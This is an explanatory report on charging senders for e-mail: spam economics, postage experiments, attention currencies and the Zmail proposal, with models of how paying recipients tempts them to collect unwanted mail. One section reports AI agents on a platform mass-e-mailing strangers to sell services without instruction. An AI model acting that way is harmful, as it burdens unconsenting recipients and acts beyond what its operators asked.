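# Charging senders for messages: how a fee deters spam, and how it tempts recipients to collect paid messages they do not want

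## Why unwanted messages are sent, and what a fee is meant to change

A sender-pays scheme requires the sender of a message to pay money, perform a computation or put down a deposit. Ordinary post works this way, since the sender buys the stamp. Internet e-mail has no such requirement, and since the early 1990s economists, computer scientists and a number of companies have proposed or built ways to add one. Most of them wanted to stop spam, the unsolicited bulk mail that advertises or defrauds. Their designs differ in how high the price is, who sets it and who receives the money. A scheme that pays recipients for accepting messages gives them a reason to accept messages that do not interest them.

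### Who decides and who pays

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not make the decision. The sender of an e-mail weighs what it might earn against what it costs to send. The recipient's time in opening, judging and deleting it is an externality, as is the cost of most of the equipment that carries it. In *Who Pays for Email?* (CircleID, 2009), the e-mail consultant John Levine pointed out that senders pay for the network only from their own end to the middle, and that recipients together spend far more on delivering, filtering and rejecting a bulk mailing than its sender spent on sending it.

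*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio is an underestimate because it leaves out costs in other countries.

Levine thinks people abuse every medium unless physical limits, restrictions on who may use it, or price ration its use. Levine had heard of flat-rate telegraph tariffs in the late 1800s that were abandoned because they attracted junk messages. The commercial services that preceded internet mail charged by the message or by the hour, and the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew, could enforce rules on its users. Internet e-mail had none of these restraints.

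Sending spam is still not quite free. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012), in *Using uncensored communication channels to divert spam traffic*, list a spammer's expenses: obtaining addresses, disguising the text to get past filters, maintaining a supply of hijacked computers to send from, and risking legal penalties. Some recipients must therefore be buying enough to cover these expenses. Chiao and MacKie-Mason conclude that a minority of recipients want the advertising, and that spammers, like other businesspeople, will mail anyone as long as the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. A fee raises that cost. Chiao and MacKie-Mason instead propose to reduce the benefit by creating an unfiltered folder for labelled advertisements, which would draw willing buyers away from the ordinary inbox and leave spammers less to earn there. NetEase, then China's largest e-mail provider, introduced something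 very similar in late 2009.

### What strangers do not know about each other

Recipients can manage unwanted mail from a known sender by unsubscribing or blocking the address. First contact, when the recipient does not yet know the sender, is harder. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) traces the whole problem to first contact. The sender knows what the message contains but not what the recipient likes, and the recipient cannot judge the message until she has spent time on it. Economists call such a private characteristic a person's type, and at first contact both types are hidden. A sender who could identify the interested recipients would gladly write only to them. Because he cannot, and postage is near zero, it makes sense for him to write to everybody.

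Blocking known offenders does not solve this, because a spammer whose address is blocked can open a new account at almost no cost. Accepting mail only from an approved list also shuts out wanted senders who aren't on it, such as a long-lost friend. Once recipients can collect money for messages, they too could take advantage of how easy it is to open accounts, by opening many mailboxes.

Paying people whose types are hidden raises two further problems from the economics of information, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the temptation to behave differently once paid, when the payer cannot observe the behaviour. A driver may park carelessly after insuring the car, and a recipient may take a payment for reading an advertisement and delete it unread. Adverse selection arises earlier, when people sign up. An offer attracts mainly the people the offerer least wants, because the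 offerer cannot identify them in advance. An advertiser who promises five cents to anyone willing to receive its mail will hear first from people with time to spare and no plan to buy. In this report, a fee-seeking recipient is someone who accepts messages for the payment and has no interest in their content.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a spammer spends $50 to send a million messages, makes one sale per 100,000 messages, and earns $30 on each sale before sending costs. The ten sales bring in $300, leaving a profit of $250, or 0.025 cents per message. Any fee above 0.025 cents per message would make the campaign lose money.

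If each recipient loses one second to the campaign, and an hour of their time is worth $18, the million messages cost recipients $5,000 in total, twenty times what the spammer gained.

In general a message is worth sending when

p × m > c + t

where p is the chance that it leads to a sale, m the profit on a sale, c the cost of sending and t the fee. With a fee of one cent, the campaign above would have to produce 335 sales per million messages to cover its costs, about one in 3,000. It produces ten.

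An even smaller fee could stop some real campaigns. Researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and watched one campaign for 26 days. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* reports that it sent almost 350 million messages and made 28 sales, for $2,731.88 in revenue. That is less than a thousandth of a cent per message before expenses, so a fee about thirty times smaller than the one in the invented example would have been enough to end it. This assumes that the person who runs the campaign pays the fee. If the messages are sent from other people's hijacked machines, the owners of those machines may be billed instead.

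Suppose a sender with a better list gets a response from 2 percent of recipients and makes the same $30 on each response. Each message is then worth 60 cents on average, so the sender keeps mailing as before despite a one-cent fee.

### Value to the sender and value to the recipient

A fee sorts messages by their value to the sender. Sometimes that is a fair guide to their value to recipients, since a high response rate means that many recipients found something they wanted. Often it is a poor one. If the fee is one cent per message, a fraudster who finds one victim in every 10,000 messages and takes $2,000 from each earns 20 cents a message and can easily pay it. A volunteer who writes to 5,000 households about a free vaccination clinic earns nothing and would owe $50.

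A modest fee would do little to deter a sender with a lot to gain, as the mailing usually described as the first spam shows. In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, wrote to about 400 people on the Arpanet at no charge, and the messages brought in an estimated $13 million in sales. Guay (2026), in *Email has never been free*, calculates that the same mailing would have cost about $200 on MCI Mail, a commercial service that opened in 1983 and charged 50 cents for a short message. Guay adds that MCI Mail customers had to send from an account the company could bill, which might have deterred a spammer even if the price did not. That second deterrent comes from making sender identities hard to obtain, which a scheme could in principle do without charging for messages.

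In Loder and colleagues' model, a message is worth s to its sender and r to a recipient who reads it, sending it costs c_s, and reading it costs c_r. Without a fee, the sender mails it whenever s > c_s. With a flat tax of t, the sender mails it whenever s > c_s + t. The recipient wants the message when r > c_r, but the sender's decision does not depend on this condition, with or without the tax. A tax set by someone who does not know r and s for each message will therefore stop some mail that recipients would have liked and let through some that harms them.

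In the model, a message benefits the two parties together whenever (s − c_s) + (r − c_r) is positive, which can be true even if the recipient does not want it. For example, an advertisement might be worth 60 cents to its sender, cost the recipient five cents of her time, and give her nothing. A perfect filter acting for her would discard it. But if the sender paid her ten cents to read it, both would gain, the sender by 50 cents (less the cost of sending) and the recipient by five. The strictly economic case for giving the money to the recipient is that she then has a reason to open mail she would otherwise delete, some of which is worth opening.

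But the 60 cents was an average that depended on 2 percent of recipients buying something, and the sender could not tell which ones would. If five fee-seeking recipients join for every genuine one, the response rate falls to a third of a percent, the average message is worth ten cents, and the sender no longer gains. Loder and colleagues concede in general terms that once payments are possible, recipients can misrepresent their preferences to capture part of the sender's potential gain.

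### Software that writes its own sales letters

Interest in charging senders has risen and fallen with the volume of unwanted mail, and in September 2026 a new source added to that volume. On the platform iLands, people set up AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on the internet without step-by-step instruction, to look for paid work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes the agents' e-mails to journalists, lawyers and academics, which offered, for instance, to check an article's facts for $20. The earnings could go towards tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for computation. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 such e-mails in a week. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen in three days, most of them asking for around $25, according to Tedium's *The Worst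 Spam Emails* (2026). *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the platform's own counter showed more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September. The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo, said a review had found no instruction from the platform to send the e-mails, and added an unsubscribe link.

These were personal letters. Finding a suitable stranger, reading their work and writing to them about it used to take a person most of an hour, and that work discouraged mass sending much as a fee would. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, had already noticed in May a sharp increase in customised promotional mail that looked like the product of a single instruction to an AI system to find 500 people and write to each. These letters take less work to send, but may take more work to deal with. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*,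 observes that an irrelevant pitch is easy to reject, whereas a plausible criticism of one's own project has to be read and thought about. With a one-cent fee, an agent asking $25 would have to make at least one sale per 2,500 messages to cover the fee, even if its computation cost nothing. Nobody has published the agents' response rate, so whether a cent would stop them is a guess. Another possible remedy is the "stamp" that Kgomo discusses, which would trace an agent's message back to a responsible human and would cost nothing to attach.

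### Where the fee goes

A sender who pays a cent per message makes the same calculation whoever receives the cent, unless he might get it back. Where the fee goes matters to the recipient because it determines whether she gains by falsely claiming to be interested in messages. The fee has five main possible destinations.

- The fee is destroyed. Computational puzzles, which make the sender's computer do some work before a message goes through, belong here: the sender bears a cost and nobody collects it. This is less wasteful than it sounds, since even a tax whose proceeds vanish can leave people better off if it makes senders choose their recipients with more care. The recipient has no motive to accept a message except the message itself.

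- A carrier keeps it, as MCI Mail did, or a government does. Christopher Caldwell's proposal of a penny tax, quoted in Reason's *Want to E-mail Me about This Article?*, would have cost someone who writes three e-mails a day about $10 a year. Recipients again gain nothing by pretending, but they also get nothing for their time, and the tax falls on letters between friends as well as on first contact. A carrier that earns money on every message has its own reason to want more of them.

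- The fee goes to charity. The recipient may be pleased about the donation, which could tilt her slightly towards accepting, but she cannot spend it.

- The recipient keeps it. She receives compensation for her time, and she receives exactly as much for a message she ignores as for one she reads with care. Levine, in the 2009 essay, expected people to game any system that passed money between the two ends of an e-mail, because the money would be real.

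- The sender gets it back if the message proves welcome. Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, compare ordinary postage, which they treat as a tax, with a bond that the sender lodges with an intermediary and loses if the recipient marks the mail as unwanted. The bond draws on the recipient's opinion after she has seen the message, which postage never does. How honest that opinion is depends on who collects the forfeited money. If a third party does, she has no financial reason to complain about mail she liked. With an attention bond, a deposit that the recipient herself may keep or release after reading, she has one every time.

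## Experiments with priced e-mail: do fees make senders more selective?

In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Yale tested e-mail postage in the laboratory. They thought it might restrain senders and also help readers, who could judge from the postage, before opening a message, how much it mattered to the sender. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002) reported two experiments in *Markets for Attention*, and Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005) reached the same conclusions in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*. Postage made senders more selective, and they sent fewer messages, but readers did not take it as a sign of importance.

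### The crossword game

Groups of participants, some of them Yale undergraduates, worked on an electronic crossword and earned money for right answers and for speed. They could e-mail each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate for e-mail, and others paid a small amount for each message they sent. According to the Yale Daily News, the players who paid for each message wrote fewer messages to fewer people, and read a higher percentage of the messages they received. They also made less money in the game.

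Loder and colleagues point out that paying by use reduced communication more than paying a flat rate for access, because once a player has paid the flat rate, the next message costs nothing extra. The difference is large for a bulk mailer. The invented spammer who made $250 from a million messages would still make $230 after paying a flat $20 for a month's access, while somebody who writes ten messages a month would in effect pay $2 for each.

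The percentage of messages read can rise just because fewer arrive, so the increase is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems. Suppose a player has time to read 12 messages. If 20 arrive, she reads 60 percent of them. If postage reduces the number to 12, she reads them all, though she reads no more than before and the messages may be no better. To judge whether senders had become selective in a useful way, we would want to know whether the group needed the messages that were no longer sent.

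### What the missing messages were worth

The lower earnings suggest that the group did need some of them. Sunder told the Yale Daily News that the price of each e-mail may have been responsible. But it is unclear from the newspaper's account whether the researchers compared earnings before or after deducting postage. If they compared them after, part of the gap may be the postage itself. The abstracts of both papers mention selectivity and signalling but not earnings, so this result deserves less weight than the other two.

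If the loss was real, the players may have stopped answering each other. In a crossword, a question and its answer both mainly benefit the player who asks. Suppose each player keeps her own winnings, postage is three cents, and a missing word is worth 20 cents to the player who lacks it. She will pay three cents to ask, but a colleague who knows the word must also pay three cents to reply and gets only goodwill in return. If he doesn't reply, he saves three cents and she loses the 20 cents she would have gained from the word.

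*GridEmail*, a 2003 proposal for regulating e-mail by price, describes the same problem in general terms, noting that a higher price filters out messages that benefit only the recipient. It proposes a separate class of service for these messages, open only to trusted senders. Loder and colleagues suggest reversing the payment, so that recipients can pay for messages, such as expert advice, that nobody would otherwise send.

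A later test had similarly mixed results. In *mimir*, Hsieh and Counts (2009) compared a real-time question-and-answer service with and without a market. The market reduced less important questions and poor answers, but they thought it might also reduce the sociable questions that keep such a community going. Erik Hayward, a Yale student on the sailing team, had raised much the same objection to postage, pointing out that a message to a team list of 50 people would cost "a bunch".

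The crossword game included no professional spammers, so postage could only prevent messages between people working on the same puzzle. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary correspondents, who would also pay under a general postage scheme, than about bulk mailers. The break-even arithmetic is probably a better guide to how bulk mailers would respond.

### Why readers might ignore postage

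If every message cost the same, as the newspaper's description suggests, a reader could not use the postage to decide which of two messages to open first. She could infer from it only that each message was worth at least a few cents to its sender.

If postage discourages answers more than questions, a message is more likely to be a request for help under the paid system than under the free one. A player racing to finish her own crossword may therefore have gained little from knowing that a sender had paid, and could reasonably ignore the payment.

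The effect of postage also depends on what senders and readers expect of each other. Suppose senders can choose how much to pay. If readers ignore the amount, senders have no reason to pay more than the minimum, so the amount contains no information. If readers open the expensive messages first, senders will pay more for urgent ones, and readers will be right to keep opening those first. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change. People who meet postage for the first time in a short game could easily stay in the pattern where readers ignore the amount and senders pay the minimum.

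### A currency for office e-mail

Byron Reeves, a Stanford professor, wanted senders to choose the fee. E-mail programs already let people mark a message as high, medium or low priority, but according to Growth Business' *The economics of email*, Reeves argued that people quickly misuse these flags until they mean nothing. His company, Seriosity, designed a virtual currency called Serios that workers could attach to messages instead.

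A 2006 patent application that names Reeves among the inventors, *Attention economy for attention to messages, tasks and resources* (Abecassis, Cheng and colleagues), describes how such a currency works. Each worker starts with a base number of units, which a central system tracks. Workers can earn, exchange and spend them, for example to buy a colleague's attention. Flagging a message costs nothing, but a worker who attaches 20 units to a trivial message has 20 fewer for an urgent one.

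*A marketplace for attention* (Reeves, Simon Roy, Brian Gorman and Teresa Morley, *First Monday*, May 2008) tested a synthetic currency that information workers at a large company attached to messages in different amounts. According to the abstract, which Ascher reproduces, the amount made a statistically significant difference to how quickly receivers opened a message. Davis (2008), in *Synthetic Currency Prioritizes Information*, reports that workers opened messages with a lot of currency sooner than messages with none, but were slower to open messages with a little.

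Reeves and colleagues' explanation is that a small amount of currency marks a message as unimportant, whereas a message with none might be important. Suppose, for illustration, that three out of ten messages without currency have an importance of 8 on a ten-point scale, because their senders forgot about the currency or were saving it, and the other seven have an importance of 2. The average for messages without currency is then 3.8. If messages with one unit attached average 2, a reader should open a message without currency first. A sender who understands this will attach either a substantial amount or nothing.

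The result might not carry over to mail from strangers. An untagged message from a colleague has a fair chance of mattering, but according to a figure Davis cites, more than 90 percent of e-mail traffic in 2007 was spam. When people expect so little from free messages, even a small payment might make a message more likely to get their attention.

Another possible explanation is that workers opened the well-funded messages first because those paid best. The currency was a payment as well as a signal. *Markets in everything, attention edition* (2007) quotes a product description saying that recipients can spend the currency they receive on their own messages. The delay in opening messages with small amounts counts against this explanation, since a worker who only wanted to collect currency would prefer a little to none.

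It is harder to rule out an effect of the messages themselves. Senders chose the amounts, and they presumably attached more to urgent messages. A colleague might open such a message quickly because it has an alarming subject line or comes from the boss, without looking at the currency. Attaching amounts at random would separate the effect of the currency from that of the message. Reeves also had a commercial interest in the idea, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

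The meaning of an amount depends on how much currency people have. *Markets in everything, attention edition* raises the questions of who would control the supply and whether office communication would go through booms and busts. If a company doubled everyone's balance, a tag of 20 units would no longer show the same restraint. Balances could also become unequal even if the total stayed the same. A manager who receives many tagged messages has more to spend, so 20 units from the manager may show less restraint than 20 from a new employee. Reeves and colleagues found that workers played different roles in the network of trades, and that the trades revealed social relationships that a count of messages missed.

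The most likely reason office workers responded to the currency when crossword players ignored postage is that the office workers could compare amounts, which senders had chosen from a limited supply. Their messages probably also varied more in importance than messages about a single crossword, and their currency was explicitly meant to show priority. Because the two studies differ in all these respects at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The studies also measured different things, since a worker can open a message sooner because of its tag without believing that the contents will be useful.

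### Scarce signals between strangers

A field experiment on internet dating comes closer to first contact than the studies of crossword players, who shared a task, and office workers, who shared an employer. For *Propose with a rose?*, Lee and Niederle (2014) ran two events with a South Korean dating company in the summer of 2008, with 613 participants. Each participant could send up to ten standard proposals over five days and then had four days to decide which proposals to accept. A randomly chosen 20 percent had eight "virtual roses" to attach to their proposals as a sign of special interest, and the rest had two. Roses were free, and each proposal could carry at most one.

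Attaching a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or 20 percent, from about one in six to one in five. The increase was largest, at more than 50 percent, when the sender belonged to a more desirable group than the recipient by the company's own index, perhaps because the rose reassured recipients who would otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. Participants with eight roses also initiated more dates than those with two. Because the extra roses were assigned at random, this comparison avoids the problem in the office trial that senders of tagged messages might differ from other senders.

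This suggests that a signal can work between strangers without a price, provided that it stays scarce. The company charged about $50 to take part in each event, which would have made it expensive to join again under another name for two more roses. On ordinary e-mail, where new identities are easy to create, a sender could collect as many free allotments as he liked. Recipients also gained nothing by accepting a proposal they did not want, because a rose was not money.

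Many participants used their roses badly. Thirty-two percent of the men and 69 percent of the women sent some proposals without a rose while they still had roses. About 30 percent of roses went to people in the most desirable group, who did not respond to them. Systems in which senders must ration signals or choose a price for each message depend on a skill that people may not have.

Hsieh, Kraut and colleagues (2008), in *Can markets help?*, tested markets for real-time communication. Earlier proofs had shown that senders and recipients could both gain if senders signalled the value of a message and recipients screened messages by price. Those proofs assumed that using the market took no effort and that strangers cared only about money. In the test, markets improved the combined welfare of senders and recipients, but a single fixed price could do better than variable prices with screening.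 A fixed price gives recipients less information, but nobody has to work out what to offer or ask.

### When the reader keeps the postage

In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunder described a postage scheme he had proposed with Kraut and Morris. Senders would attach any amount they liked, the recipient's screen would display it, and the money would move from the sender's escrow account to the recipient's. Recipients could sort their mail by postage, delete anything below a chosen amount and let friends through regardless. Sunder expected postage to show recipients how important a message was, an effect the laboratory experiments had not found. Letting senders choose the amount might produce this effect, as it seems to have done in the office.

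But paying the recipient in cash makes her behaviour harder to interpret. If she opens the message with the highest postage first, she may think it is important or she may want the money, and the sender can't tell which from how quickly she opens it.

IGERT's *Price-based online knowledge markets* summarises an experiment by Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) at Google Answers, a service where people paid strangers to answer questions. The researchers posted real library reference questions at different prices. Higher prices brought significantly longer answers but not better ones, though answerers with better reputations did give better answers. Someone who has to ask a question can easily see how long an answer is but may not be able to tell whether it is good.

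The people who answered questions at Google Answers had to write something, but a recipient in Sunder's scheme would only have to accept mail. She could get more of it by giving her address to every advertiser who asked. The crossword players and office workers could not do this, because they received messages as members of a group and could not open extra mailboxes to collect more postage.

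## Zmail: what happens when the recipient is paid for every message

Sunder's scheme let senders choose the postage. Zmail, a proposal by four computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, fixes it at one "e-penny" per message, worth about a cent, and the whole e-penny goes to the recipient. Kuipers, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Zmail*, argue that the money should go to the reader rather than the company that carries the mail, because the reader's attention is the most important resource an e-mail uses up.

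Others had already proposed paying recipients. In *Selling interrupt rights*, Fahlman (2002) proposed that strangers make a binding offer of money before their call or e-mail could get through. A recipient annoyed by the interruption could press a button to collect the money; otherwise the stranger would pay nothing. Zmail pays the recipient an e-penny automatically on delivery, whether or not she opens the message.

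### How an e-penny moves

Each user has two balances with her e-mail provider, one in ordinary money and one in e-pennies, and can convert between them. Suppose Ann, a customer of provider A, writes to Ben, a customer of provider B.

1. Provider A checks that Ann has at least one e-penny and has not reached her daily sending limit. Otherwise the message does not go out.
2. Provider A takes an e-penny from Ann's balance, adds one to the count it keeps for provider B, and sends the message.
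3. Provider B delivers the message, adds an e-penny to Ben's balance, and subtracts one from the count it keeps for provider A.
4. Ben can use the e-penny to send a message of his own, or sell it to provider B for a cent.

The providers buy e-pennies from a central bank when their stock runs low and sell some back when it gets too large. About once a week or once a month, the bank asks every provider for its counts. Each provider holds its outgoing mail for ten minutes so that messages in transit can arrive, then reports its counts and resets them to zero. If A has sent B 1,000 messages and received 700 from B, A should report +300 for B, and B should report −300 for A. If the two numbers don't add up to zero, at least one provider has misbehaved, and the bank can investigate.

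A year earlier, Levine (2004) had described three big obstacles to e-mail postage in *Re: the e-postage argument*. Somebody would have to check every stamp with its issuer, thousands of providers would have to settle their accounts with each other, and spammers would charge their postage to the owners of hijacked computers. Zmail deals fairly well with the first two. There are no stamps to check, because the receiving provider trusts the sending provider's count, and the providers trade with one bank instead of sending each other thousands of cheques a month. This works only if providers are mostly honest, and Kuipers and colleagues assume that the bank has admitted only "good guys". Levine still objects to postage in general. In *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, a July 2026 message to a mailing list on internet history, Levine (2026) called it a superficially appealing bad idea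 that won't go away.

Hijacked computers are a more serious problem for Zmail because the recipient keeps the fee. A criminal who controls someone else's computer can make it send messages to his own mailbox and collect the money. In *E-Stamps*, an essay about an idea he had around 1995 and now opposes, Brad Templeton predicts viruses that make millions of people e-mail an offshore address. Goel, Hofman and colleagues worry in *CentMail* (2009) that hijackers would "funnel the money to themselves". Levine warns in *Attention Bonds* (2008) that criminals could also collect payments without hijacking computers, by inducing people to write to them.

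Zmail's daily sending limit reduces the damage. When a user reaches the limit, the provider blocks further mail for the day and warns her to check for viruses. With a limit of 100 messages, an infected computer can cost its owner at most a dollar a day. But a criminal with 10,000 such computers could collect $10,000 a day until the owners reacted.

The bank's check does not detect recipients who accept unwanted messages to collect the fee. If Ben accepts 500 advertisements that he will never read, both providers count 500 messages, so the bank finds no discrepancy.

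### Mailing lists get their money back

A volunteer who runs a mailing list with 2,000 subscribers would pay $20 to distribute one post. Kuipers and colleagues therefore make an exception for mailing lists. When a list message arrives, the subscriber's provider or e-mail program automatically sends back an acknowledgement that returns the e-penny. The list's software processes these acknowledgements, so nobody has to read them, and it can remove addresses that stop sending them.

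A subscriber who disabled the acknowledgements could keep her e-pennies until the list removed her. E-stamps have the same problem, and Templeton suggests a remedy in which each new subscriber gives the list owner a stamp that never expires. If she cashes a stamp from a list message, the owner cashes hers and removes her from the list, so she gains nothing.

Commercial newsletters could use the same acknowledgements, so that subscribers would earn nothing and nobody would subscribe for the money. But Kuipers and colleagues rely on commercial mail to supply e-pennies to people who send more than they receive.

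### Who breaks even

Kuipers and colleagues expect Zmail to raise the cost of sending spam at least a hundredfold, and the response rate a spammer needs by a similar factor. Bulk advertising would continue, but it would be profitable only when sent to people likely to be interested. Nobody would have to define spam, so spammers would gain nothing by disguising their messages. Recipients could regard an unwanted advertisement as a windfall, since they would be paid for receiving it.

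Users who receive as many messages as they send would neither pay nor profit, apart from a small initial balance to cover fluctuations. Somebody who sends 20 messages a day and receives 15 would pay out five more e-pennies a day than they received, or about $18 a year. Kuipers and colleagues say that such a user can avoid this expense by "subscribing to some commercial email services in which she is interested".

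But she gets the same e-penny for mail that does not interest her. Suppose she needs five commercial messages a day to cover her shortfall and can find only two daily mailings she would like to read. She can make up the difference with three more, about fishing tackle, office furniture and cruises, and send them to a folder she never opens. She also has a reason to collect more than five, because she can sell spare e-pennies for cash.

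An earlier version of the proposal, Gautam's student report *Stamping Out Spam* (2004), was more open about the attraction of being paid. Gautam, one of the four Zmail authors, says that users won't adopt a new e-mail system unless it benefits them directly. If they were paid, "they would happily accept email from these spammers". But Gautam concludes that spammers would write only to people who will actually read the message. A spammer can't do this if people who have no intention of reading are just as happy to accept his mail. Templeton, who imagined a 32-cent stamp, also thought that many people might be glad to earn that much for every piece of junk mail.

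### How fee-seeking subscribers end a mailing

The following simple model uses invented numbers and does not come from the Zmail paper. A company sends a newsletter to anyone who signs up. Each message to an interested subscriber is worth $2 to the company on average, because some of these subscribers buy things. A message to an uninterested subscriber is worth nothing. The company must pay every subscriber 50 cents per message, and it can't tell which subscribers are interested.

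With 100 interested subscribers, each issue brings in $200 and costs $50, so the company gains $150. Each fee-seeking subscriber who joins reduces that gain by 50 cents, so 300 of them reduce it to zero. If one more joins, the company loses money on each issue and stops the newsletter.

In general, suppose there are i interested and u uninterested subscribers, an interested one is worth v to the sender, and the fee is f. The sender continues only if

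i × v ≥ (i + u) × f

which is the same as

i / (i + u) ≥ f / v.

For the list to break even, the interested share of subscribers must be at least the fee divided by the value of an interested subscriber. Here that is 50 cents divided by $2, or one quarter, so 100 interested subscribers are worth enough to cover the fees for themselves and 300 others.

Up to that point, the fee-seeking subscribers mostly transfer money from the company to themselves. For each one, the company loses 50 cents, and the subscriber gains 50 cents minus the value of the time she spent. The 301st does much more harm. When the newsletter ends, the company loses $200 in sales per issue, the 100 interested subscribers lose their 50 cents and a newsletter they wanted to read, and the 300 earlier fee-seeking subscribers lose their income.

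The subscribers would be better off if they could agree to stop at 300, but they don't know how many of them there are and can't keep others out. The 301st subscriber also gains by joining, since she gets 50 cents for every issue the company sends before it gives up. Kuipers and colleagues call spam a tragedy of the commons, in which each sender overuses a free, shared resource. When recipients keep the fee, the sender's budget becomes another shared resource that recipients can overuse.

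With a fee of one cent, as in Zmail, the same company would be much safer. Only 0.5 percent of its subscribers would need to be interested, so 100 interested subscribers could support 19,900 others. But many newsletters earn far less than $2 per reader. If a newsletter earns five cents per interested reader and issue, 20 percent of its subscribers must be interested. With 100 interested subscribers, 401 fee-seeking ones are enough to end it. So mailings that earn little per reader would disappear first, however much their readers like them.

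The model assumes that the company learns nothing about individual subscribers. In practice, the company might drop those who never buy, or use other senders' ratings of them. But dropping non-buyers would also remove interested people who are slow to decide.

### The safe range

A fee could avoid this problem altogether if it were too small to be worth collecting. Let w be what an average message is worth to a spammer after his other costs, and let k be what it costs a recipient, mostly in time, to claim the fee for one message. Spammers stop if f is greater than w. People with no interest in the mail stay away if f is less than k. A fee does both if

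w < f < k

and such a fee exists only if claiming it costs the recipient more than the message is worth to the spammer.

The invented spammer earned 0.025 cents per message. If a recipient spends five seconds opening and acknowledging each message, and her time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent per second, claiming each fee costs her 2.5 cents. Any fee between 0.025 and 2.5 cents, such as one cent, would deter the spammer without tempting her to collect messages she doesn't want. The 50-cent fee in the newsletter example is far above this range, since it pays for 100 seconds of her time.

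These limits depend on the spammers and recipients involved. A one-cent fee for five seconds' work amounts to $7.20 an hour, which would attract people who earn less than that. Deterring a fraudster who makes 20 cents per message would take a fee above 20 cents, but almost anyone would gain by claiming a fee that high, so no fee could deter him without also tempting recipients.

At least one service made claiming the fee more work. Virus Bulletin's *Putting a price on spam* (2006) describes Boxbe, a forwarding system whose members could charge strangers up to $99 per message. Members had to acknowledge each message they received, so that they couldn't set a low fee and collect it on advertising without doing anything. Such a requirement doesn't have to burden people who want the mail. If collecting the fee is optional, as in Fahlman's design, they can read the message without claiming the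 money. In the newsletter example, if all 100 interested subscribers did this, the company could support 400 fee-seeking subscribers instead of 300.

Zmail pays the recipient of each message automatically. In a longer version of the Zmail paper, Kuipers and colleagues compare it with SHRED and Vanquish, two schemes in which the recipient has to take an extra action to make the sender pay, and the money goes to the sender's provider. They object that this action is more work than deleting the message and earns the recipient nothing. Automatic payment is better for a recipient who never asked for the message, but it also removes the effort that would deter recipients who seek fees.

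### Automation and extra accounts

If providers credit the fee automatically, the recipient's only work is signing up, and one sign-up can bring many payments. Suppose a recipient needs 30 seconds to subscribe to a mailing that sends 200 messages a year. Her time is worth 15 cents, or 0.075 cents per message. At a penny per message, she earns $2 for half a minute's work, which is $240 an hour. The safe range shrinks to 0.025 to 0.075 cents, and the e-penny, at one cent, is well above it.

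Software can also do the signing up. ClickZ's *Could E-Mail Postage Produce Pick-Pockets?*, apparently from early 2004, describes a bot that signed up one of the site's addresses for thousands of Yahoo Groups and hundreds of newsletters. A technician told ClickZ that 14-year-olds could write such programs. The postage then under discussion would have gone to e-mail providers, so ClickZ worried mainly about people using bots to run up their enemies' bills. If the recipient kept the postage, a bot's owner could profit directly.

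ClickZ thought postage would make senders ask new subscribers to confirm by e-mail before sending them anything else. Confirmation would limit the losses, but under Zmail the request itself would pay the recipient a penny. A bot that requested 5,000 subscriptions would collect $50 without confirming any of them.

Writing the software takes time, and with a single account it might not be worth it. Suppose it takes a day, worth $144, and each account costs ten cents to open and receives 2,000 paid messages a year. One account would earn $20 in the first year and cost $144.10. With 1,000 accounts, the owner would earn $20,000 and spend $244. That is where cheap identities matter, as companies that paid people to surf the web found out. The cost of claiming one message is

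k = h + (a + F/n) / m

where h is the work done on each message, a the cost of setting up an account, F the cost of the software, n the number of accounts, and m the number of paid messages each account receives. More accounts reduce F/n, and more subscriptions per account increase m.

| How the recipient collects | Cost of claiming one message | Safe range for the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Signs up by hand and spends five seconds on each message | about 2.6 cents | 0.025 to 2.6 cents |
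| Signs up by hand, and the provider credits the fee automatically | 0.075 cents | 0.025 to 0.075 cents |
| Uses software to run 1,000 accounts | about 0.012 cents | none |

In the last case, any fee that deters the spammer is also worth collecting. Some mailings could still succeed. At a cent each, 1,000 false subscribers would cost the company that earns $2 per interested reader only $10 per issue. The same subscribers would turn a $4 gain per issue into a $6 loss for the newsletter that earns five cents per interested reader.

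Making accounts expensive to open or withholding the first payments would increase k. Templeton suggested that each person might get the first $10 of stamps free but not be paid for the first $10 redeemed, so that ordinary users would rarely have to handle money. This rule would also hurt recipients who use many accounts to collect fees. With one-cent messages, an account would earn nothing until it had received 1,000 of them, and an account that received 2,000 would earn half as much as it would without the rule.

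### Paying the recipient only part of the fee

The sender's decision depends on the full fee, but the recipient's depends on what she gets. If she receives a share q of the fee, people with no interest in the mail stay away when q × f is less than k, so the safe range becomes

w < f < k / q.

If the recipient gets a tenth of the fee, the upper limit on the fee is ten times as high. It rises from 0.075 to 0.75 cents for the recipient who signs up by hand and gets paid automatically, and from 0.012 to 0.12 cents for the owner of 1,000 accounts, so there is again a range of safe fees. A full e-penny would still be too much in both cases. At that price, the recipient's share would have to be about 1 percent to deter the owner of 1,000 accounts.

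Recipients might end up with a small share anyway. In *How much money is there in e-postage?*, Levine (2005) imagines ten billion stamped messages a day at a penny each, or $100 million a day, with the stamp bank taking 10 percent. Levine expects internet providers to demand most of each penny, because their users wouldn't much want a lot of the stamped mail. In Fahlman's scheme, an agent would also keep a percentage, and most users would probably earn a negligible amount. Fahlman didn't mind, because he saw the fee mainly as a deterrent.

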